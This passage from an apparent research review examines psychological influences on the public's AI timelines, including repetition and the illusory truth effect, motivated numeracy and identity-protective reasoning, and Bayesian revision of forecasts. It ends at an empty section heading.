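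Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2023), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, note that in most settings people hear true statements more often than false ones, so trusting familiar statements can be reasonable. But people don't seem to know how much repetition affects them. In one of the paper's experiments, participants predicted how repetition would change their own and other people's judgements of truth, then made such judgements after a two-day delay. They underestimated the effect, especially on themselves, and their predictions were unrelated to how strongly repetition affected them. Readers who know about the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, therefore can't simply correct for it.

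### Repetition and independent evidence

Hearing a prediction many times is a good reason to believe it if each hearing brings new evidence. Suppose a reader gives some milestone a 20% chance of happening by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. An informed source then predicts that it will happen by then, and the reader thinks such a source is twice as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. The odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. If ten such sources reach the same view independently, the odds double ten times, and the reader should be more than 99% sure. But if ten articles all quote one executive, the reader has heard from only one source and should still be 33% sure.

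Most cases fall between these two. Agreement among ten researchers who have all studied the same benchmark results is stronger evidence than one researcher's view, but weaker than agreement among ten independent sources. An executive who sticks to a prediction after a year of new results also provides some new evidence, while a reprint of the original interview provides none.

People's trust in the researchers probably isn't the main reason that repetition increases belief in laboratory studies. Participants may learn something from the first showing of a statement, though the second adds no information. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, point out that being told something is normally a reason to believe it, and participants who rate how interesting a statement is may assume that the researchers are showing them facts. A warning that some of the statements are false should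 remove that assumption, but Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was not significantly smaller in studies that gave one.

### The argument about timelines

For repetition to distort the public's timelines, several things have to be true:

1. Repetition makes statements seem truer.
2. It goes on doing so when people hear a statement many times.
3. It works on opinions and unwelcome claims as well as trivia.
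4. It works on statements about the future.
5. It changes the probabilities and dates that people give, and not just their ratings of a sentence.

There is a lot of evidence at the top of this list and very little at the bottom.

### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). g is the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

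Some researchers doubt that anyone can summarise these studies in one figure. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that they planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because too many papers left out the numbers they needed. Ye and colleagues had the same problem. Of their 366 effects, 136 lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked a correlation needed for the calculation, so they filled the gaps with typical values from other studies. When they used the lowest and highest values instead, the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The missing numbers are therefore unlikely to have created the effect, although this check doesn't show whether the papers that omitted them were worse in other ways.

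For AI predictions, the conditions that shrink the effect matter more than its average size. The effect was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, which are much closer to the way people hear about AI. Ye and colleagues suggest that headlines are often less ambiguous than trivia, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more careful. The effect nearly disappeared, at 0.10, when participants had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they read it, though this protection seems to last only about two days.

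The experiments may also exaggerate the effect of repetition in ordinary life. In nearly all of them, each participant rated repeated and new statements in the same list, which makes the familiar ones stand out. Someone reading an article about AI doesn't see its prediction in a list of unfamiliar ones. Only five of the 366 effects came from studies in which one group rated repeated statements and another rated new ones. Those five averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so the effect in that setting could be zero or larger than usual.

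### Many repetitions

Hassan and Barber tested the effect of repeating a statement far more often than a typical experiment does. In their second experiment, 57 participants saw trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, they rated those statements and new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Times seen before | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
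| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen together added 0.09. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant.

Hassan and Barber describe the rise as logarithmic, and a logarithmic curve fits the ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings level off even faster. On their logarithmic scale, going from one showing to nine should have added more than twice as much as the first showing did, but it added slightly less than the first showing.

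These numbers come from a small group, since many of the 151 people who agreed to take part dropped out and a few failed attention checks. Participants also saw all the repetitions in one sitting, whereas news coverage spreads them over months. Hassan and Barber suspect that this spacing would make the effect stronger.

If repetition affects belief in AI predictions as it does belief in trivia, most of the increase in belief comes from the first few exposures. This makes it less worrying that some predictions get far more coverage than others. Someone who has heard "AGI by 2027" thirty times and "AI is a bubble" ten times would find both familiar, and the extra twenty exposures should make little difference.

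### Opinions and unwelcome claims

A timeline is a forecaster's opinion, and repetition seems to increase belief in a statement less when people recognise it as an opinion. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 552 participants. In one, participants sorted statements by topic, such as sports or geography, and later rated their truth on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised the ratings of social and political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83. The increase was statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.2 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

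In the other two experiments, participants began by saying whether each statement was a fact or an opinion. Repetition then had no detectable effect on opinions. Repeated general opinions that participants had correctly labelled even got lower ratings than new ones, at 4.22 against 4.46 in the second experiment. That reversal is less convincing because it compares only the old statements that people had recognised as opinions with all the new statements, including some that they might have taken for facts. Still, the results suggest that wording matters. A reader might class "AI will reach human level by 2030" as a fact and "one executive expects AI to reach human level by 2030" as an opinion, and repetition would then increase belief in the first more than in the second.

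Repeating a claim can make it seem truer even to people whose existing views conflict with it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Americans who accepted climate science. Participants saw a mixture of claims, some typical of climate scientists and some of sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, they rated the truth of old and new claims from 1 to 6. Seeing a sceptical claim once beforehand raised its average rating from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment, with 47 people, and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second, with 110. The effect also appeared among the 36 participants who were most alarmed about climate change.

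Participants still rated the scientists' claims as truer overall, so repetition didn't overturn their views. Ratings of new sceptical claims were close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were unsure about the particular claims despite their firm views on climate change. Many people may similarly have a strong general attitude to AI but no settled opinion about a given date. Jiang and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts beyond fifteen minutes, or whether it would hold for claims that threaten people's sense of identity, as politically divisive claims often do.

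### Whether beliefs change or only ratings

People may rate a repeated prediction as truer only because the sentence feels familiar, without changing what they believe. If so, repetition would affect few timeline surveys, because a survey that asks "In what year will this happen?" doesn't show respondents the sentence they have heard before.

Mikell and Powell tested this by looking at what the repeated statements implied. If exposure to a claim makes people believe it, it should also make them doubt whatever contradicts it. Some participants saw the false statement "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". They later judged whether the space shuttle Columbia had disintegrated over Texas in 2003, which is true but hard to reconcile with the false statement. Fluency could make the Columbia statement seem truer, because its topic is related, but it can't easily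 explain why people would find it less true.

Across three experiments, with 378, 286 and 475 participants after exclusions, exposure to a statement raised ratings of statements it implied and lowered ratings of statements it contradicted. The second experiment gives the clearest result because researchers told participants that some statements were false and asked only how interesting they were, so nobody had committed to an answer they might later want to stick to. The effect on implied and contradicted statements was about as large as the effect on the repeated statements.

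This is good evidence that repetition can change beliefs, at least slightly and briefly. But in the other two experiments, the effect was less than half as large, and its interval only just excluded zero. Participants also took the test in the same session as the exposure. If the result holds for AI, someone who keeps reading that AGI will arrive in 2027 might become less willing to believe that most of today's jobs will still exist in 2035, even if they have read nothing about jobs.

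### Statements about the future

AGI's arrival is a future event, and the closest evidence on how repetition affects belief in future events comes from people imagining their own lives. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau asked young adults to imagine specific events in the coming month, such as a bike ride or a museum visit. Participants pictured each event for 15 seconds and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen, then later repeated both steps twice.

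In the first experiment, 32 participants chose five events that fitted their plans and five that didn't. Imagining the events repeatedly had no effect on belief in either kind. In the second experiment, 69 participants chose five events they were sure would happen and five they were unsure about. Belief in the events they were sure about again didn't change, but belief in the uncertain events rose. By the third time participants imagined them, the odds of a higher belief rating were 75% greater than at the start. This increase disappeared once Garcia Jimenez and colleagues controlled for how easy the events had become to imagine, as the fluency account would predict.

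Most people are uncertain about AI timelines, so this evidence suggests that they can be influenced. Swedes who are convinced that AI will never do every job are probably harder to influence.

This is at most a hint that repetition affects belief in future events, because imagining one's own bike ride is very different from reading a prediction about technology. People have some control over whether they go to a museum, and thinking about the visit may remind them of reasons to go. Participants also imagined the scenes themselves, while most people get their AI timelines from someone else.

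### From truth ratings to dates

None of these experiments asked participants to estimate the probability or year of a public event, and none repeated a prediction about AI. Any claim that repetition has shifted beliefs about AI timelines is therefore an inference from research on other subjects. Studies that show people an AI timeline once can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of new information, because a first showing provides both.

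In the 2018 survey of Americans, the middle half of the probabilities given for high-level machine intelligence by 2028 ran from 30% to 70%. If the answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 30 percentage points. By this rough calculation, repetition could raise the probability by about 11 points at the average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, or by about 5 points at the headline effect of 0.17.

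The survey's median answers rose by about 1.6 points for each year between 2028 and 2038. A rise of 11 points is therefore equivalent to expecting the milestone about seven years sooner, and a rise of 5 points to expecting it about three years sooner. This assumes that repetition raises probabilities as much as it raises truth ratings, which it may not. Even seven years is much less than the 17-year difference that Grace and colleagues produced among AI researchers just by changing the form of the question.

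A shift like this wouldn't necessarily make timelines less accurate. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repetition on true and false statements, so repetition can make beliefs more accurate when the repeated prediction is right. LEAP's public sample expected too little progress on mathematics and programming benchmarks. If AI companies' optimistic claims about these skills influenced people's forecasts, the forecasts were probably more accurate as a result. Repeated warnings of mass unemployment by a fixed date could make forecasts less accurate, since the labour market has so far changed little.

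### When repeated predictions fail

Once a predicted date has passed without the event happening, familiarity with the prediction may reduce people's trust in it and in the person who made it. With storm and disaster warnings, people who have heard false alarms may take the next warning less seriously, which is known as the false-alarm or "cry wolf" effect.

It is reasonable to lose some trust in a forecaster after a failed prediction. Suppose a reader thinks an executive is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose predictions come true 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose predictions come true 20% of the time. The reader should give the executive's first prediction a 50% chance of coming true. If it fails, the chance that the executive is a good forecaster falls to 20%, and the reader should give the second prediction a 32% chance. If that fails too, the third should get about 24%.

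This distrust should not extend to the milestone itself. If someone wrongly predicted AGI by 2025, it might still arrive by 2030. A reader who relied on that person should return to roughly what the other evidence supports, which is unlikely to be "never". One executive's failed prediction is also little reason to distrust forecasters who disagreed with the executive all along.

In some experiments that Ye and colleagues reviewed, researchers told participants after the exposure phase which statements were false. Participants later rated those statements as less true than new ones. The effect was large (g = −1.12) but is based on only seven estimates. These experiments show that people can learn to reject a familiar claim, but they don't show that people then distrust the next claim from the same source, as a false-alarm effect requires.

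Repetition can also lower trust before a prediction has failed. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed between one and seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition alone made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust and their belief in the claim. Executives who repeat predictions about AI while selling AI products may well provoke the same suspicion.

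The false-alarm effect is probably weaker for AI predictions than for storm warnings. People usually know within hours or days whether a storm has arrived, but an AI prediction may take years to fail and is often too vague for anyone to be sure that it has. For example, Elon Musk suggested that AI would probably exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Many people who heard this won't have checked whether it came true, and some will have forgotten the date. Ye and colleagues note that labelling a source as unreliable may help only if people remember the label when they judge the claim. By the same reasoning, people who remember a failed prediction may trust its author less, but those who have forgotten the failure may just find the author's next prediction familiar.

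## Identity-protective reasoning about AI

Identity-protective reasoning means weighing evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark someone as a member of a group. In the United States, for example, the belief that gun bans increase crime is associated with being conservative. Repetition should move everyone who hears a prediction in the same direction, but identity-protective reasoning can move people in opposite directions, because a prediction that suits one group may embarrass another. If a belief about when AI will reach some milestone came to mark group membership, better evidence about AI might do little to make the public's timelines more accurate.

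Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, argue that identity-protective reasoning can make sense for the individual. One voter's mistake about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but friends and colleagues may stop trusting a person who takes the wrong side. Similarly, a shop assistant's expectations about AGI won't make it arrive any sooner. The parallel is imperfect, because someone choosing what to train for can lose a lot by misjudging what AI will soon be able to do.

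Kahan and colleagues also think that very few facts become marks of identity. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement across a wide range of supposedly contentious scientific issues. So we should not assume that AI timelines are partisan just because people argue about them.

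### What it is easily confused with

Identity-protective reasoning differs from wishful thinking, which is believing what one would like to be true, because it can lead people to hold beliefs they wish were false. For example, someone whose friends all expect AI to cause a catastrophe may cling to that forecast while hoping it is wrong.

Optimism about one's own prospects also differs from identity-protective reasoning. A translator who thinks AI will replace most translators, but not her, is comparing herself favourably with other people. She may be mistaken, but no group needs to share her belief or reward her for holding it.

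Identity-protective reasoning is hardest to distinguish from unbiased reasoning by people who started with different beliefs. Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Both read about a new result that they consider twice as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Each should double the odds, which takes Ana to 89% and Ben to 33%. They still disagree by 56 points, although they gave the evidence the same weight. Ben would be protecting his identity if he dismissed the result and stayed at 20% because people like him don't believe in AGI.

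People who weigh the same evidence differently may have good reasons. Someone with strong grounds for thinking a study's result is false can sensibly suspect that the study is flawed. A fair test of identity-protective reasoning therefore needs a question whose right answer doesn't depend on people's prior beliefs about the world.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues tried to build such a test with a small table of numbers. In spring 2013 they gave it to 1,111 American adults. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

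| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The table suggests that the cream does harm, since 75% of the 298 people who used it got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't. Most people wrongly conclude that the cream works, either because the 223 users who got better outnumber the 75 who got worse, or because they outnumber the 107 non-users who got better.

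Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows were now cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. For each topic, the researchers also made a second version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Each participant saw only one of the four versions, and the researchers asked only what the data showed.

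Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, more than would be expected from random guessing. When the problem was about a skin cream, 75% of the best scorers on a nine-question test of numeracy (skill and care with numbers) got it right, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. When it was about a gun ban, people did better if the right answer suited their politics.

Kahan and colleagues compared two explanations of public disputes about science. If people disagree because they misunderstand data, the partisan gap should be smaller among those who are good with numbers, but it was larger. The researchers used a statistical model fitted to the answers to compare typical partisans whose side the data supported with typical partisans whose side it contradicted. The first group was 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly among people with low numeracy,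 and 45 points more likely among people with high numeracy. That 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

The researchers' explanation is that liberals and conservatives who are good with numbers end up further apart because they use their skill only when they dislike the first impression. In one version, banning guns seems at first glance to reduce crime but is actually associated with more of it. On this account, a liberal likes the first impression and stops there, while a conservative dislikes it and looks again. Only conservatives who can do the arithmetic then find the right answer. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely to be right than less numerate ones. The corresponding advantage for liberals was 11 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With the headings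 swapped, the advantage was 32 points for liberals and only 3 for conservatives.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The experiment found that people read data better when it suits their politics, and that numeracy makes this bias worse. The second finding made the paper famous, but later studies have mostly supported the first and failed to replicate the second.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found biased reasoning in general but no sign that numerate people were more biased. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to pick the correct one, even if it contradicted their beliefs. The psychologist Mark Brandt replied on the website of Kahan's research group that the study provided very little evidence about the original claim. It began with only 66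 students, 1% of whom were conservative, and each answered several problems rather than one. Brandt is right, because a sample with about one conservative is too small to measure how numeracy affects conservatives.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) ran a larger European study, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, with 746 participants, mostly British. They replaced gun control with a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation. Political outlook again affected who read the table correctly. Numeracy didn't increase the bias, but the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and ran out of money, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which makes it hard to tell good reasoners from very good ones. Unlike participants in the American study, everyone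 had also spent ten minutes researching the topic beforehand.

Reviewers disagree on how to count the replication attempts. Connor and colleagues listed four main replications, all successful, although the original team had run one of them. Three years later, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The counts differ partly because most of the failures were more recent, and partly because the later list leaves out two American studies that Connor and colleagues had counted as successes. Reviewers also disagree about *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which fixed its analysis plan in advance. It did not clearly confirm the effect, but Stagnaro and colleagues call the result mixed, while other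 reviewers count it as a failure to find the effect.

Members of the original team responded to the failures by arguing that the effect shows up only in large samples of typical Americans, and that the critics had used small groups of volunteers who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They tested 2,355 people from a panel chosen at random from American households, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro and colleagues used the original numbers, and covered health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation as well as gun control.

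Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among those above it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that numeracy cures the bias. Still, this is much better evidence than any earlier attempt provided, and it counts heavily against the idea that people who are good with numbers are the most partisan readers of data.

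The basic bias doesn't appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read similar data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all of which Americans argued about bitterly. The two parties did about equally well in every version.

### Whether the bias is identity-protective

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, raise a problem that would remain even if the numeracy effect were real. By Kahan's definition, people protect their identity by giving unwelcome evidence less weight than it deserves, but they find nobody doing this in the explanation of the gun-control result. The numerate conservative who dislikes the first impression does a calculation and gets it right. The liberal who likes the first impression accepts it, as most people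 do with the skin cream. Identity motivates the conservative to reason but doesn't distort the reasoning.

They also point out a gap in the explanation. Numerate people did the calculation for the skin cream data, which didn't threaten them, so the absence of a threat can't be why they skip it when the gun data seem to support their views. Perhaps they are afraid of what they might find, but that would be avoiding evidence, which is different from misjudging it.

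This seems right as a criticism of the argument from numeracy. It matters less for the accuracy of people's beliefs, because a person who double-checks only unwelcome results will end up with biased beliefs even if every calculation is correct. It matters more for what might help. If people misjudge evidence to stay loyal to a group, clearer evidence should achieve little, but if they simply haven't done the sums, someone else can do the sums for them.

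Results in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) favour the second possibility. Participants saw a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, and then saw it again with some help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, while putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. The second look can't fully explain the larger reduction, since participants had one in both experiments. Much of the bias seems to come from people relying on their opinions when a problem is too much trouble to work out.

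People can fall back on an opinion for reasons unrelated to identity. Someone who can't work out the gun table has to guess, and if they believe gun bans reduce crime, they will naturally guess that the data show this. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of prior beliefs and identity by controlling for what participants already believed about the topic. The effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is some evidence that identity has a real effect, but a short survey measures beliefs roughly, and any influence of beliefs that it misses gets counted as an effect of identity.

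People tend to read data better when it suits their side, probably by about ten points on a hard problem, and group loyalty may be part of the reason. For AI timelines, the room for this kind of bias is mostly in how people interpret the data. It takes no arithmetic to see that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% to 94%, but working out whether that makes AGI likely by 2035 is much harder than reading a four-number table, and there is no agreed answer to check against.

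### Whether AI timelines mark political identity

Party loyalty can distort people's beliefs about AI timelines only if they know which timeline their side expects them to hold. There is little sign so far that they do.

The largest relevant experiment concerns AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Two thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers randomly gave other participants one of three statements by an invented politician. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one.

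People's views shifted towards the statement they read. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement's effect came entirely from people who had started out as pessimists, while the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. If these people had been defending beliefs that marked their group, they should have resisted the opposing message. The effects didn't differ significantly between the political left and right.

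The statements didn't move people to act either. Participants could sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, and both the optimistic and the balanced statements reduced the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points. Among people willing to sign, these two statements shifted support towards the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest this is why politicians have mostly left AI alone, since parties look for issues that mobilise their supporters and this one seems to calm people down.

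That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show what would happen if real leaders took sides. The invented politician had no party, so participants couldn't tell which view their own side held. The data are also two years old, and a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no lasting effect on their policy preferences. The researchers also didn't ask participants when they expected anything to happen. The result is best read as evidence that, in late 2024, opinions about AI and jobs were still weakly held enough for a few paragraphs to shift them.

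Other researchers see the beginnings of a partisan divide. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians that sorted people into four types. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "sceptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration, and the types were also associated with how people voted. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers think politicians could easily exploit these differences.

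A link between people's beliefs about AI and their votes isn't evidence of identity protection. A warehouse worker may expect machines to replace people because of what is happening in the warehouse, and may vote for a party that promises to protect jobs for the same reason. The worker's belief about AI then comes before the vote, or both come from the job. To show identity protection, researchers would need to find people adopting a view of AI because their party holds it, or discounting evidence because the other party likes it.

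Support for restrictions on AI is also weak evidence of a person's timeline. Someone can want strict regulation because they expect powerful AI by 2030, or because they think current AI is unreliable and companies exaggerate what it can do. If both kinds of people vote for the same party, its supporters will agree about policy but not about timelines. The sceptics in the four-way classification probably have longer timelines than the substituters, but the survey measured expected economic effects, not dates.

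*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of just over 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, reports no statistically detectable difference between Democrats and others in whether they saw AI as a threat to jobs in general. But Democrats were 8 or 9 points more likely to see a threat to their own careers. If fear of AI had become a mark of party identity, the difference should have shown up on the general question, which is the one politicians argue about. A difference only in how people see their own careers is more likely to reflect the kinds of work they do.

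Beliefs about AI timelines may well be marks of identity in much smaller groups, such as people who work at AI companies or who have built a reputation on criticising them. Someone in these groups who changed their mind about AGI could lose friends or a job. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested such groups. If true, it would matter for the public mainly because the news repeats these people's predictions.

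### Jobs and human identity

AI could also threaten identities other than political party. People take pride in their professions, and in being able to do things that machines can't. These identities could in principle explain errors that party can't. The public, experts and superforecasters share the identity of being human, and all three groups underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

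In *Defending Human Identity*, Wang (2026) reports ten studies on people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, meaning that whatever AI gains, humans lose. According to Wang, this belief makes people averse to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity. They then defend themselves by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when the task was one that humans and AI share, but weaker when the task was dangerous.

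Someone who denies what AI can already do will expect every later milestone to take longer. However, Wang's results come from a conference poster, and its abstract gives no sample sizes, measures or effect sizes. Self-interest is also a simpler explanation than identity for the aversion to AI. People who expect AI to take what they have would dislike it most where it does their own kind of work well, and would mind least if it took over the dangerous jobs. Self-interest less easily explains why people would deny that AI is competent, since a worker who is worried about being replaced has good reason to judge the replacement accurately. The denial is a mistake only if it concerns something that AI can demonstrably do. A lawyer who has watched a chatbot invent court cases may have good reason for a low opinion of it.

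In EIG's survey, only 24% of workers called AI a threat to their own careers, while 42% called it a threat to the availability or quality of jobs in general. A gap like this can arise even when every worker judges the risk correctly, so it doesn't show that many of them were fooling themselves. Suppose a hundred workers all know that AI will eliminate exactly 24 of their jobs, and know which 24. Then 24% would say that AI threatens their own career, and 100% could truthfully say that it threatens jobs in general, which is a gap of 76 points.

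To detect people's optimism about their own prospects, researchers would have to ask them about others in the same position. If most accountants thought that AI threatened the typical accountant more than themselves, some would have to be mistaken. That would show optimism about themselves rather than loyalty to accountancy, because an accountant protecting the profession would deny that AI threatens accountants at all.

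The rest of EIG's results fit simpler explanations: AI use and general pessimism. Workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to jobs, and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own careers. EIG suggests that using AI shows people its limitations, although people who dislike AI may also avoid it. Workers were also more worried about AI if they were dissatisfied with their careers, thought that good jobs were hard to find, or thought that America no longer values hard work. General pessimism explains all three results, whereas the idea that contented workers were protecting an identity they valued explains at most the first. Of the variation in worry about jobs that EIG's statistical model could explain, pessimistic beliefs accounted for about 47%, AI use for about 37%, and characteristics such as age, income, party and type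 of work for only about 16%.

Occupation may still matter for some people. Battiston and colleagues found that the political statements in their study moved most people towards the middle but made opinions more polarized among those whose jobs were most exposed to AI. These people have the most to lose, so the result could reflect professional pride or ordinary concern about income.

Most Swedes said that AI would never do every type of job, but a need to feel superior to machines may not explain why. If that need strongly shaped people's answers, it should also have made the Americans surveyed in 2018 sceptical, but they gave very short timelines.

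A more direct test would use a milestone that resolves soon. Researchers could ask accountants and lawyers to forecast AI's next scores on an accounting exam and a law exam, and pay them for accuracy to give them a reason to say what they believed. If each profession gave lower forecasts for its own exam than the other profession did, that might only mean that its members knew how hard the exam was. But if those forecasts also fell further below the actual scores than the other profession's did, pride in the profession would be a much better explanation than knowledge of the exam.

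## How people revise a timeline when evidence arrives

Someone who had a sensible AI timeline in 2024 may have a bad one by the end of 2026 if they never revise it as news arrives. Some people instead overreact, treating each new model as proof that AGI is close or that progress has stalled. To judge whether someone has revised too little or too much, we need a standard for how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief.

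### How far a belief should move

Suppose Nadia gives a 20% chance that AI progress over the next few years will be fast and an 80% chance it will be slow. A new model then passes a difficult test. She thinks this result had a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow.

Imagine 100 possible worlds that match her beliefs. Progress is fast in 20 of them, and the model passes the test in 12 of those. Progress is slow in the other 80, and the model passes in 12 of those too. Nadia now knows that she is in one of the 24 worlds where the model passed. Half of them are fast, so her belief should rise from 20% to 50%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

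$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.60}{0.15}=\frac{1}{4}\times 4=1.$$

The 4 is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. People under-react when they revise less than this ratio requires, and over-react when they revise more. If Nadia stopped at 35%, she would be treating the result as about twice as likely under fast progress, when she believes it is four times as likely. At 70%, she would be treating it as more than nine times as likely.

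If the model had failed, Nadia would be in one of the other 76 worlds. Progress is fast in only eight of them, so her belief should have fallen to about 11%. Before the test, she had a 24% chance of moving up to 50% and a 76% chance of moving down to 11%, which average out to her original 20%. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't expect her belief to rise on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Someone who has to move their timeline earlier year after year is therefore probably under-reacting, though a single such revision isn't evidence of this.

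How much Nadia should revise her estimate depends on how informative she thinks the test is. If she had thought the model had a 50% chance of passing even under slow progress, the same result should have moved her only from 20% to 23%. So to judge whether someone who made a small revision under-reacted, researchers need to know how informative that person thought the evidence was.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

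Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way to revise a belief but not by how much, so their revisions stay too close to a moderate size.

In an extreme case, a person might double the odds however strong the evidence is. Starting from 20%, they would always move to 33%. A rumour with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should take them only to 22%, while a breakthrough with a ratio of 10 should take them to 71%. If people update by the same amount on all AI news, their timelines could shift too much over a year of minor announcements and too little after one major result.

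Specialists sometimes publish numerical revisions to their timelines. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives its author's estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. The estimate fell from about 25% at the start of 2025 to about 15% after the release of GPT-5 that summer. This is a fall in odds from 1:3 to about 1:6, so the author treated the year's evidence as nearly twice as likely if AI was going to miss that date than if it was going to meet it.

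Seven months later Cotra revised in the other direction, after a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, starting from the best model then measured, which had a five-hour horizon. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that figure to 24 in case the pace had picked up. The 12-hour model came out only two and a half months after the five-hour one.

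The 12-hour reading was weak evidence on its own because its confidence interval was so wide. The estimates also depend on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but still thought the January forecasts looked much too conservative. That seems right, because if the true figure was anywhere near 12 hours, one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach the figure Cotra had meant as an even bet. Skilled forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts, which suits evidence this noisy.

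### Telling people a date

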